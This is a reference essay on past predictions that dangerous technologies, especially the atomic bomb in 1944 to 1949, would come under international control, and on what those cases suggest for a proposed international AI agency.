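# Past predictions that a dangerous technology would come under international control, and what they suggest for an international AI agency

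## What international control means, and how to judge a prediction of it

International control of a technology means that rules or bodies above the level of individual states govern it. The phrase became common in the 1940s, when scientists and officials argued over what to do about atomic energy. But people were already predicting in the 1930s that an international authority would take charge of aircraft, and they later predicted the same for the atom, outer space, biology and the internet.

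Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest technology on that list. On 21 September 2026 the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked the members of the United Nations (UN) to "explore" founding an international body that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading countries in AI, signed.

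Earlier predictions that a dangerous technology would come under international control are evidence about whether an international AI agency will be created. Their terms need clarifying first, because people have used "international control" for arrangements that have little in common.

### One phrase, many arrangements

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) defines international control, as the phrase was used in the 1940s, as effective international regulation of atomic weapons and their underlying science "through multilateral agreements or an international organization". That definition covers very different arrangements, as the paper's summary of seven proposals from July 1944 to June 1946 shows. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged international control without saying how it would operate. Two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James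 Conant, wanted a free flow of scientific information and inspections by an international organisation. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written by consultants to the US State Department, would have handed a UN authority the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous reactors. The Soviet plan of June 1946 would have banned atomic weapons and left each state to punish violators under its own domestic law.

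For years, the rival governments continued to use the same words for different plans. Time's *No Progress Report* described an American plan for an agency that would own all atomic energy and decide by majority vote without a veto, and a Soviet counterproposal that "also calls for international control and inspection" but on quite different terms. A 1946 prediction that international control was coming could therefore have been right under one meaning and badly wrong under another.

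Proposals for governing AI vary in much the same way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. Some propose an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted and inspected peaceful nuclear energy since 1957. Others propose a club of advanced states that keeps essential inputs, especially chips, from outsiders. At least one group has revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea.

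### The control scale

This reference uses its own control scale to distinguish these arrangements. The scale has no standing in law or scholarship, and others might reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

- Level 0: nothing agreed. During the 1930s governments negotiated at the World Disarmament Conference over reductions in every category of weapon. The conference collapsed in 1937, as Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a UN handbook, recount. While the talks lasted they would have counted as level 1; what they left behind is level 0.
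- Level 1: talks, declarations or voluntary commitments. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons. The statement created no legal duty. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from November 2026, is a more recent case.
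- Level 2: binding rules without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but its parties never set up a system for checking compliance.
- Level 3: binding rules that an international inspectorate checks. The IAEA does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for chemical weapons.
- Level 4: an international body that owns, licenses or operates the dangerous activity. The example here is a plan that governments never carried out. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces its summary: an international agency conducts "all intrinsically dangerous operations in the nuclear field", while nations and their citizens carry on the safe ones under licence.

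The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most in practice. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of international security agreements, says that the IAEA and the OPCW have strong inspection powers and that the biological convention is weak because it lacks them. (Dual-use technologies have both peaceful and harmful uses.) It concludes that any AI agreement will probably have to rest on verification, meaning some way to check that parties keep their word.

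The level measures how strict an arrangement is on paper, so a high level does not guarantee that the arrangement works. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in 1946, asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous atomic activities, which is level 4. In the same speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he conceded that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression.

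The September 2026 appeal is a declaration, which puts it at level 1. The institution its signatories have in mind could reach level 3 if its standards were binding and "verification" meant inspectors. The scale separates the two, while a headline that twenty countries back an AI agency could lead readers to confuse them.

### Which states the rules bind

A level describes how strict the rules are, but not whether they bind the leading states, meaning those ahead in the technology when governments negotiate its control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, as Tulliu and Schmalberger explain, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and states that had them promised not to help others get them. Both groups promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but inspection is compulsory only for the states without nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore at level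 3 for Japan or Germany and well below that for the United States or Russia.

Forecasting questions about AI differ on whether the United States and China must take part. Under the rules of one betting question, Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force*, the members need not include either country, so a watchdog made up of twenty middle powers would count as a yes. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probability estimates, has questions of both kinds. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), which sets no condition on membership in its headline, stood at 50% for the years before 2030 in a snapshot of December 2024. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19% for 2030 in July 2025. I expect some of the gap comes from requiring both countries, but not all of it can be put down to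 that, because the snapshots are seven months apart, both are old by now, and a treaty is different from an agency.

### How a rule comes to bind a state

Most of the proposals in this history involve the UN, where two bodies matter. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can debate, set up commissions and make recommendations, but its resolutions on security are not binding. In 1948 it approved the American plan for atomic energy by a large majority, with only the Soviet bloc against, but the plan was never carried out.

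The UN Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every UN member state. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a substantive decision by voting against it. Both leading states in AI have this veto, so the only UN body with the power to compel states cannot compel either of them.

In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements to the UN General Assembly, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. These discussions are level 1 on the scale.

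The other route is a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. Joining usually takes two steps, signature and ratification. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that signs a treaty requiring ratification is not yet bound by its terms, but it signals that it is willing to continue and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can sometimes join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty itself normally sets how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, but some treaties never enter into force, so the signing date is a poor point at which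 to count a prediction as fulfilled.

### Predictions, warnings, proposals and fears

People make four kinds of statement about international control that are easy to confuse. One is a prediction, which is a claim about what will happen. A pessimistic example comes from a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, in which more than 80 percent said they expect AI governance to be fragmented.

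In a conditional warning, the speaker predicts catastrophe unless a technology is brought under control. In June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and that failure would make every man the slave of fear. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this a "fearful prophecy" that proved all too accurate, but it was accurate only about what would follow if control failed. Baruch did not say how likely governments were to agree to control, so his speech cannot count as a forecast of it, right or wrong.

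Some people turn the warning into a prediction by arguing that the greater the danger, the more everyone gains from agreement, and so the more likely agreement becomes. Zaidi and Dafoe give a careful version of this argument, in which existential danger makes radical cooperation "more feasible", and then ask whether powerful people would make the right decision. Whether the argument holds depends on what governments did when they faced such dangers.

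A proposal is a claim that control should happen, and people propose things they do not expect to get. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians believe the Soviet government never expected anyone to accept its plan of June 1946 and put it forward for propaganda. The consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report seem to have sincerely believed that their plan could work, but that is a weaker belief than expecting governments to adopt it. The appeal of September 2026 is also a proposal, and a cautious one, since its signatories asked states only to "explore" an institution.

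Someone who voices a fear expects control to come and thinks it would be bad. American officials came close to this in the same month. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Neither man said that global governance would come about. When people who govern a leading state voice a fear of international control, that is evidence against its happening, because they are in a position to block it.

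Distinguishing the four affects the count of failed predictions. Proposals are easy to make, so counting every failed proposal as a failed prediction would make forecasters look far worse than they were.

### What makes a prediction scoreable

Even a sincere prediction may be too vague to check. For example, "The world will have to bring AI under international control" can never be proved wrong because it has no date, and almost any declaration would fulfil it. A prediction can be scored when it specifies a technology, a date and a level of control.

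Questions on forecasting sites come closest, but their wording still needs careful reading. The Metaculus question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* requires the participation of at least three countries of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. It stood at 35% in July 2026. The date and membership are clear, but a body that only held meetings and published reports could satisfy the headline question, so the 35% does not estimate the chance of an inspectorate. The Metaculus question about an agency "like IAEA" suggests level 3 by its comparison, but it covers "transformative" AI systems, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which systems those are.

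Dates matter because control can come late. The Metaculus question on a treaty that includes the United States and China has several deadlines. The one for 2025 resolved as no, and in July 2025 the forecasts were 19% for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 40% for 2040. A forecaster who predicts a treaty by 2030 and sees it signed in 2038 was wrong about the date but right about the direction, and a fair record shows both. A forecast can also be partly right about the level of control. In 1946 the American government sought level 4 for atomic energy, and eleven years later the IAEA was founded with powers to inspect but no monopoly. Marking a 1946 forecast only "true" or "false" would lose most of this information.

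### From the claim to a probability

Judging a prediction of international control starts with specifying the claim: which technology, what level of control, by when, and whether the leading states take part. The next step is to collect comparable cases. Nuclear weapons are the dominant comparison in the literature on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think them an especially promising case, but caution that the whole episode is a single observation and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They name aviation, chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications and the internet as other technologies for which governments created or considered international regimes.

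Counting how often the predictions came true, at what level and after how long, gives a base rate, which is the frequency of an event in comparable past cases and the starting point for a forecast. This base rate will be rough because there are so few technologies to count. It takes many resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster's 70% is sound or should have been 60%, and here there are only a handful. The sample is also biased, because it includes only technologies alarming enough that somebody predicted control.

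There are few past cases, so the reasons predictions came true or failed matter as well as the count. If the same obstacle stopped agreement on both aircraft and nuclear technology, then whether AI faces that obstacle is better evidence than the count alone. The partial successes should be compared separately, as possible models for an AI agency. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that such differences can be instructive, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

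A forecaster should give a probability only after these steps, starting from the base rate for the level in question and adjusting it up or down for the ways AI differs from the earlier cases. Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences that lower the probability, including the lead of private companies and the greater difficulty of verification. The forecaster should date the estimate and state whether it assumes that the United States and China take part.

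## The atomic bomb, 1944 to 1946: who expected international control and what they proposed

Between July 1944 and June 1946, many scientists, officials and members of the American public came to want international control of the atomic bomb, but few predicted it. Most statements that people now remember as predictions were warnings about a world without control or proposals for achieving control. Niels Bohr came closest to predicting it, but his prediction depended on a step that the American and British governments then refused to take.

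### Bohr's forecast and its condition

Bohr learned of the joint American and British bomb project in 1943, after he escaped from occupied Denmark. On 3 July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Franklin Roosevelt, and they discussed it at length that August. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long passages from the memorandum.

He warned that unless governments agreed in time to control the new materials, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". But he thought other governments would welcome an approach and answer it with "loyal co-operation". In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he wrote that once governments had had time to think about the consequences of refusing, an understanding "could hardly fail to result".

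Bohr reasoned that every government had a motive to agree to international control because the danger was common to all. Guarding against secret bomb-making would require great openness about science, industry and military preparations, and he expected that openness to create trust on other questions too. He thought the Americans and British had to make their offer while the bomb was unfinished and the Allies still had a common enemy. If they waited, he warned, it might look like coercion, "in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

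The first memorandum was vague about how control would work. The second outlined a system in which every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would be open to international control, and a standing committee of experts would advise an international security organisation. This is level 3 on the control scale, and its reach would have been wider than that of any inspectorate since.

On 19 September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the project, code-named "tube alloys" in Britain, with a view to an international agreement (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Nobody made the early approach, so we cannot know whether his forecast was right. His remark about delay fits what happened in 1946, when the United States offered a plan while it was still making bombs. But this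 only weakly supports his remedy, because the Soviet Union had started its own bomb project during the war, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, and its leaders might have wanted a bomb however early the invitation came.

### Warnings and proposals of 1945

In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the US Secretary of War a report that was mainly a warning. *The "Franck Report"* (1945) said that without an effective agreement, the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of a bomb. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

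The scientists were more careful about control itself. They called it "a difficult problem, but we think it soluble", and thought that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent agreement. They advised the government on what to do with or without an agreement, but did not estimate how likely one was. They proposed two methods of control. Governments could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate enough material for a bomb, which would also rule out atomic power. Or they could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium mined. Both methods need international agents on site, so both belong at level 3.

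Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind that summer. In a paper he gave President Harry Truman in July, he doubted that the United States could safely share the discovery with Russia under any system of control until Russia became freer. By 11 September Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, had concluded that the bomb could not be used to bring about that change. He now wanted to approach Moscow directly, and he warned that Soviet distrust would grow if Washington negotiated with the bomb on display. Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, supported him and summarised the proposal, which was to talk with Britain and then offer Russia an agreement to limit the bomb's use in war and encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy.

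Truman instead preferred Vannevar Bush's suggestion to negotiate with many countries at the UN, which Stimson had specifically advised against. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, Secretary of State James Byrnes liked Bush's plan because it put off any need to deal with the Soviets on substance. His one question was what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime.

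On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration, which Williams calls the first of many efforts to control the bomb. They declared that no adequate military defence against atomic weapons was possible and that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" of them (text as read by Truman, Truman Library, 1945). Many Americans disputed the second point because they thought other countries lacked the industry to build a bomb, but the prediction came true in 1949. The leaders proposed that their three countries take the initiative, but said that responsibility lay with "the whole civilized world".

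The proposal quickly led to a UN commission on atomic energy, which Stalin agreed to in December 1945 and the General Assembly created in January 1946. The world had therefore reached level 1 within six months of Hiroshima, and predictions of talks had already come true.

### World government

Some advocates thought that controlling a single technology was not enough. In an interview in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government, entrust their military power to it and give it the secret of the bomb. He admitted that he feared such a government could be tyrannical, but he feared another war more. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in 1946 that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*,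 a best-seller in 1945, made a similar case, and in 1947 several American groups that favored world government merged to form the United World Federalists.

These writers went beyond level 4 because they wanted an authority over all major weapons. They wrote to warn and propose, and neither Einstein nor Russell gave a date or probability. Russell was willing to press the Soviet Union to join even at the risk of war, which suggests he did not expect its government to do so freely.

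### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work on the narrower problem, and the committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. They finished their report in under two months. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

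The consultants started from the idea most people had, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check. They concluded unanimously that this would fail if nations kept their own atomic industries, because much of the work that leads to atomic power also leads to a bomb. An inspector at a national plant would therefore have to judge what the operators intended to do with the product, and could rely on little except the government's word.

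The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, because they could not look for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a factory that separated bomb-grade uranium. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and the inspected country would resent the inspections.

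The consultants gave the most weight to the danger of rivalry. If nations competed for uranium and plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants accepted inspection as a vital part of any system, but thought it could work only after something else had reduced what inspectors had to do.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

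The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that only an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, could lawfully mine uranium or run plutonium reactors and separation plants. Inspectors would not have to work out why anyone else had opened a mine or built a plant, because doing so would itself be a violation and a "red light" to warn other governments.

The scheme depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield bomb material only with uranium's help, and both metals occur in high concentrations only in special geological conditions. An authority that held both would therefore control the first step in making any bomb. The consultants doubted that anyone would soon reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Hydrogen bombs need a fission explosion to set them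 off, so uranium remained the material to control.

The Authority would own the mines, refineries, plutonium reactors, separation plants and stockpiles. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, partly so that no government could discover a route to a bomb before the Authority did. It would lease the fuel it produced to users rather than sell it. If it suspected secret work at a site it had no right to enter, it could make its case to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to admit the Authority's staff.

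The consultants called an activity "dangerous" if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning them into a weapon. The Authority would run those activities. "Safe" activities would stay with nations, companies and universities, under varying degrees of supervision. The clearest example was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science. Small research reactors also counted as safe, as did, less certainly, large power reactors that burned specially treated fuel and contained no uranium or thorium from which to breed more. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel, so the Authority would have run about half of the world's atomic power.

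The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that the Atomic Development Authority keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous activities as knowledge grew. This would give an international body a lot of power, and the report did not settle which changes would need the consent of governments.

### Denaturing

In the special treatment, called denaturing, the Authority would mix the bomb isotope with a suitable other isotope of the same element. The fuel would still run a reactor but would not make an effective bomb. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so no ordinary chemical process could separate the two again. Franck's committee had already mentioned the idea in 1945, and the consultants relied on it heavily, since every reactor that nations could operate was to run on denatured fuel.

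They acknowledged that a country could remove the added isotope in a complex plant smaller than the wartime ones, and that better bomb designs might some day use the fuel as it was. Even so, they thought a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium. Once uranium-238 dilutes uranium-235 below a certain concentration, a practical bomb is impossible. But a country with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution, and much of the enrichment work is already done. Later plants, which use gas centrifuges, are also far smaller and easier to hide than the wartime factories.

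The hope was wrong for plutonium. The available diluent, plutonium-240, releases stray neutrons that can set a bomb off too early and reduce its force. This makes a bomb harder to design, but the mixture can still explode because plutonium-240 also sustains a fast chain reaction. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which it disclosed in 1977. Power reactors fuelled with plutonium therefore belonged in the dangerous category. The Authority would have had to run or closely guard far more than half of the industry, and governments would have had to give up more as a result.

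### Seizure, warning and the American bombs

An authority that owned dangerous plants had to plan for a government seizing one by force. The consultants did not think UN guards could be more than a token. They wanted the charter to spread mines, plants and stockpiles among countries so that no nation held a decisive share. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would know its intentions and could take over the plants on theirs. Keeping stockpiles small and mostly denatured would lengthen the time anyone needed to get a bomb.

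The plan therefore offered a warning period, followed if necessary by an arms race from roughly equal positions. Other governments would not have to defeat a violator at once, but they would have to notice the violation, agree on what they saw and act in time. The plan also meant building plants that could be used to make bombs in countries that had none.

Countries would have reached equal positions only late in the plan. The Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then move to production plants, and deal with explosives last. The consultants left the schedule to negotiation. In their covering letter, Acheson's committee wrote that the United States would have to stop making bombs "at some stage", but that neither proposing the plan nor founding the agency obliged it to stop. The American government would decide when to stop through its own constitutional processes.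 The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still be ahead.

This arrangement was much less attractive to the Soviet government, which would have had to admit foreign geologists to its territory at an early stage while the United States kept its bombs with no date for giving them up. The Soviet counter-proposal of June 1946 put the ban on weapons first.

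The consultants declined to predict how this would turn out. They wrote that they had not tried to discuss how to get other nations to agree.

### What Americans told the pollsters

*The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis by Graham (1989), collected American polls on international control of the atomic bomb. Gallup asked repeatedly whether the UN Security Council should control the secret of making atomic bombs, or whether the United States and England should "keep this secret to themselves". Some rounds named only the United States. Support for keeping the secret was 73 percent in August 1945, 64 percent in October, 68 percent in April 1946 and 75 percent in October 1946. Support for Security Council control never rose above 25 percent.

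Other questions drew very different answers. In March 1946 the National Opinion Research Center, another polling organisation, asked whether the "world organization" should pass and enforce a law that no country could make atomic bombs, and 72 percent said it should. Seventy-five percent favoured international teams of inspectors who could search any property in any country. In July, 58 percent preferred eventual international control to leaving each country free to make its own bombs.

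Eberhart (1947) helps explain the contradiction. She reported on surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini, that used long interviews as well as ordinary polling. Although 98 percent of people had heard of the bomb, a third could not say even in general terms what the UN was for. Most opponents of UN control thought it meant giving the secret of the bomb to foreigners. Many of them had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway, but they did not connect the two answers.

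Fear of the bomb also produced little pressure for a solution. When interviewers asked people how worried they themselves were about the bomb, half said not at all, and only a quarter admitted to worry. Most of the unworried still thought the bomb dangerous, but considered it a matter for others. One said, "I let the government worry about it." Well over a third of the public expected the United States to develop a defence before anyone else had a bomb. These answers count against the claim that a great enough danger makes agreement likely, at least where the claim relies on voters. Franck's committee had been sure that Americans, once informed, would support all attempts to make the bomb's use impossible. Americans did support control in principle, but not the sharing of knowledge that it required.

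These questions mostly measured what people wanted. Public expectations depended heavily on the Soviet Union. *The Cold War and Public Opinion* (Lydgate, 1947) compared polls from the end of the war with polls from a year later. Lydgate, who edited the Gallup Poll, wrote that within a year of Japan's surrender "almost nobody thought Russia would co-operate with us", fewer than half of voters were satisfied with the UN's progress, and 65 percent expected another war within 25 years.

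Graham's figures show a milder fall. The share of Americans who expected Soviet cooperation averaged 48 percent from July 1942 to September 1945, 37 percent from October 1945 to the end of 1946, and 22 percent from 1947 to 1949. More than a third still expected cooperation while the UN commission held its first talks, though people who expected it had rarely been a majority even during the wartime alliance. By October 1947 fewer than 15 percent thought the negotiations had a good chance of success.

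Graham argues, against most historians, that public opinion affected the outcome. He says the public's wish for negotiations, together with British pressure, pushed a reluctant administration into talks, and that the public's refusal to share the secret of the bomb later made it impossible to soften the American position. The second claim is easier to accept than the first, because opponents of control could appeal to a simple and stable majority against sharing the secret, while only 29 percent of the public had heard of the official American plan in July 1946.

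### Those who expected failure

Some of the people closest to the plan did not expect other governments to accept it. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, opposed international control in 1945, as Graham recounts, but in March 1946 he signed the covering letter that called the consultants' work "a definitely hopeful approach". After Truman appointed Baruch, Lilienthal wrote in his journal that, according to Oppenheimer, Baruch and his staff were eager to begin negotiations but had "no hope of an agreement", and were already talking about preparing the American public for a Russian refusal.

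In June 1946, *Time* magazine correctly judged that no plan for international control would work in the world of that year. Unlike most of the hopeful statements, this forecast had a date.

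## How the Baruch Plan failed, 1946 to 1949

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet plan on 19 June. The Commission had twelve members, the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada. Its talks continued, with breaks, for more than three years. The American and Soviet governments never agreed on whether the United States should give up its bombs before or after other countries accepted control.

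### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the proposal by Lilienthal's consultants for an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would run all dangerous atomic work. His main addition, in a speech that Atomic Archive reproduces, was a set of penalties fixed in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and obstructing its work. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over these penalties. He argued that a government that seized a plant might make a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a long debate.

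*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts how the idea of penalties that no country could veto divided the Americans. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues opposed the penalties because they thought a control system could only give warning of a violation, and that war would probably follow. Baruch thought a warning was worth very little and wanted the public to know that. President Truman sided with Baruch, which reversed American policy. A year earlier, the government had supported the veto in the UN Charter so that nobody could order American troops into action without its consent.

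Baruch also gave private companies a larger role. The consultants had wanted the Authority to own and operate every uranium mine. Mining executives lobbied Baruch against this, and a mining engineer on his own team thought it unmanageable. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a word that left the details open. In a later memorandum, the Americans explained that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium mined, but that national or private operators could keep running the mines.

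Baruch left the worldwide survey of atomic raw materials near the start of the process, where the consultants had put it. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, publicly attacked this in September 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking Moscow to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped the process after learning Soviet secrets and giving away little.

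### Who would have to move first

Gromyko proposed that disarmament come first. His convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy all existing bombs within three months of its entry into force. Only the United States had any at the time. A system of supervision would follow, but Gromyko did not describe it, and he insisted on keeping the veto.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
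|---|---|---|
| First | States open their territory to a survey of uranium and thorium, and the Authority takes control of both metals. | The United States destroys its bombs within three months, and all states renounce the weapon. |
| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous plants and licenses the rest. The United States releases information as each stage requires. | Each government passes its own laws to punish violators. |
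| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has, once control and punishment are working. | States accept international supervision, in a form still to be agreed. |

Each government's plan required the other to give up its main protection first, which was secrecy for the Soviet Union and the bomb for the United States. Neither government offered much assurance about what would come afterwards. Soviet delegates conceded that nothing guaranteed a control treaty would follow the ban. American delegates would say only that the United States would give up its bombs when safeguards gave security to everyone. Truman had written to Baruch in July 1946 that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure that nobody else could arm.

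A timetable that alternated the two sides' concessions might have narrowed the gap. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), the sociologist Edward Shils, who followed the talks closely, reported that the Americans and their allies never tried to work one out in the Commission. He called this a serious omission, since even a Soviet refusal would have shown that the Americans had done all they could.

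On the control scale, Gromyko's opening offer was a level 2 ban with a promise of something stricter later.

### From the first vote to the last meeting

On 24 July 1946 Gromyko told the Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to rescue the talks by moving them to technical questions. In the autumn a scientific committee that included a Soviet member reported that it knew of no scientific reason why effective control should be impossible. The committee had deliberately left politics out. The Soviet member called the committee's information "limited and incomplete", which was fair, since most of it came from American publications.

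That October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had just complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled him that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not mention control, and suggested adding inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin approved two days later. The historian David Holloway, who summarises their correspondence in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

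Baruch meanwhile pressed for a vote before the end of the year. Several delegates who supported him wanted a softer text on the veto, and the Chinese delegate still hoped for unanimity. At the end of December the report passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

According to Wu and the Wilson Center, the final vote took place in the Commission, which sent its report to the Security Council on 31 December. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Council, but the Council had eleven members in 1946 and could not have cast twelve votes. The difference matters because the Soviet Union had no veto in the Commission, so its abstention did not block the report. It did have a veto in the Council, which debated the report without agreement and returned the subject to the Commission in March 1947.

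The history published by OSTI describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, but Shils's account suggests the talks still had a small chance of success. On 18 February Gromyko proposed twelve amendments, one of which appeared to accept international management of existing plants. Agreement looked closer for about two weeks. Then, on 5 March, presumably on new instructions from Moscow, he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

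On 11 June 1947 the Soviet government made its first detailed proposals. International inspectors would visit declared plants periodically, check the accounts of nuclear material and carry out special investigations where they had grounds for suspicion. The majority objected that inspectors who normally saw only declared plants would have little chance of finding a hidden one. Gromyko also showed some interest in national quotas for atomic activities, but the majority did not pursue the idea. Shils thought they should have, even though it would probably not have led to an agreement.

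The Commission adopted a second report in September 1947, again with ten votes in favour, but this time the Soviet Union voted against and Poland abstained. In a third report, in May 1948, the Commission said it was deadlocked and asked for the talks to stop. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and insisted on more talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In November the Assembly suspended the Commission's work, and in January 1952 it replaced the Commission with a Disarmament Commission to deal with all weapons.

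### How long Americans expected their monopoly to last

How much the United States would give up by agreeing to international control depended on how long its nuclear monopoly would otherwise last. A twenty-year lead was much more to give up than a four-year lead, and many influential Americans expected the longer one.

General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three estimates in three months of 1945. In September he thought the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a powerful country would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy, and probably twenty. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects these estimates and many others.

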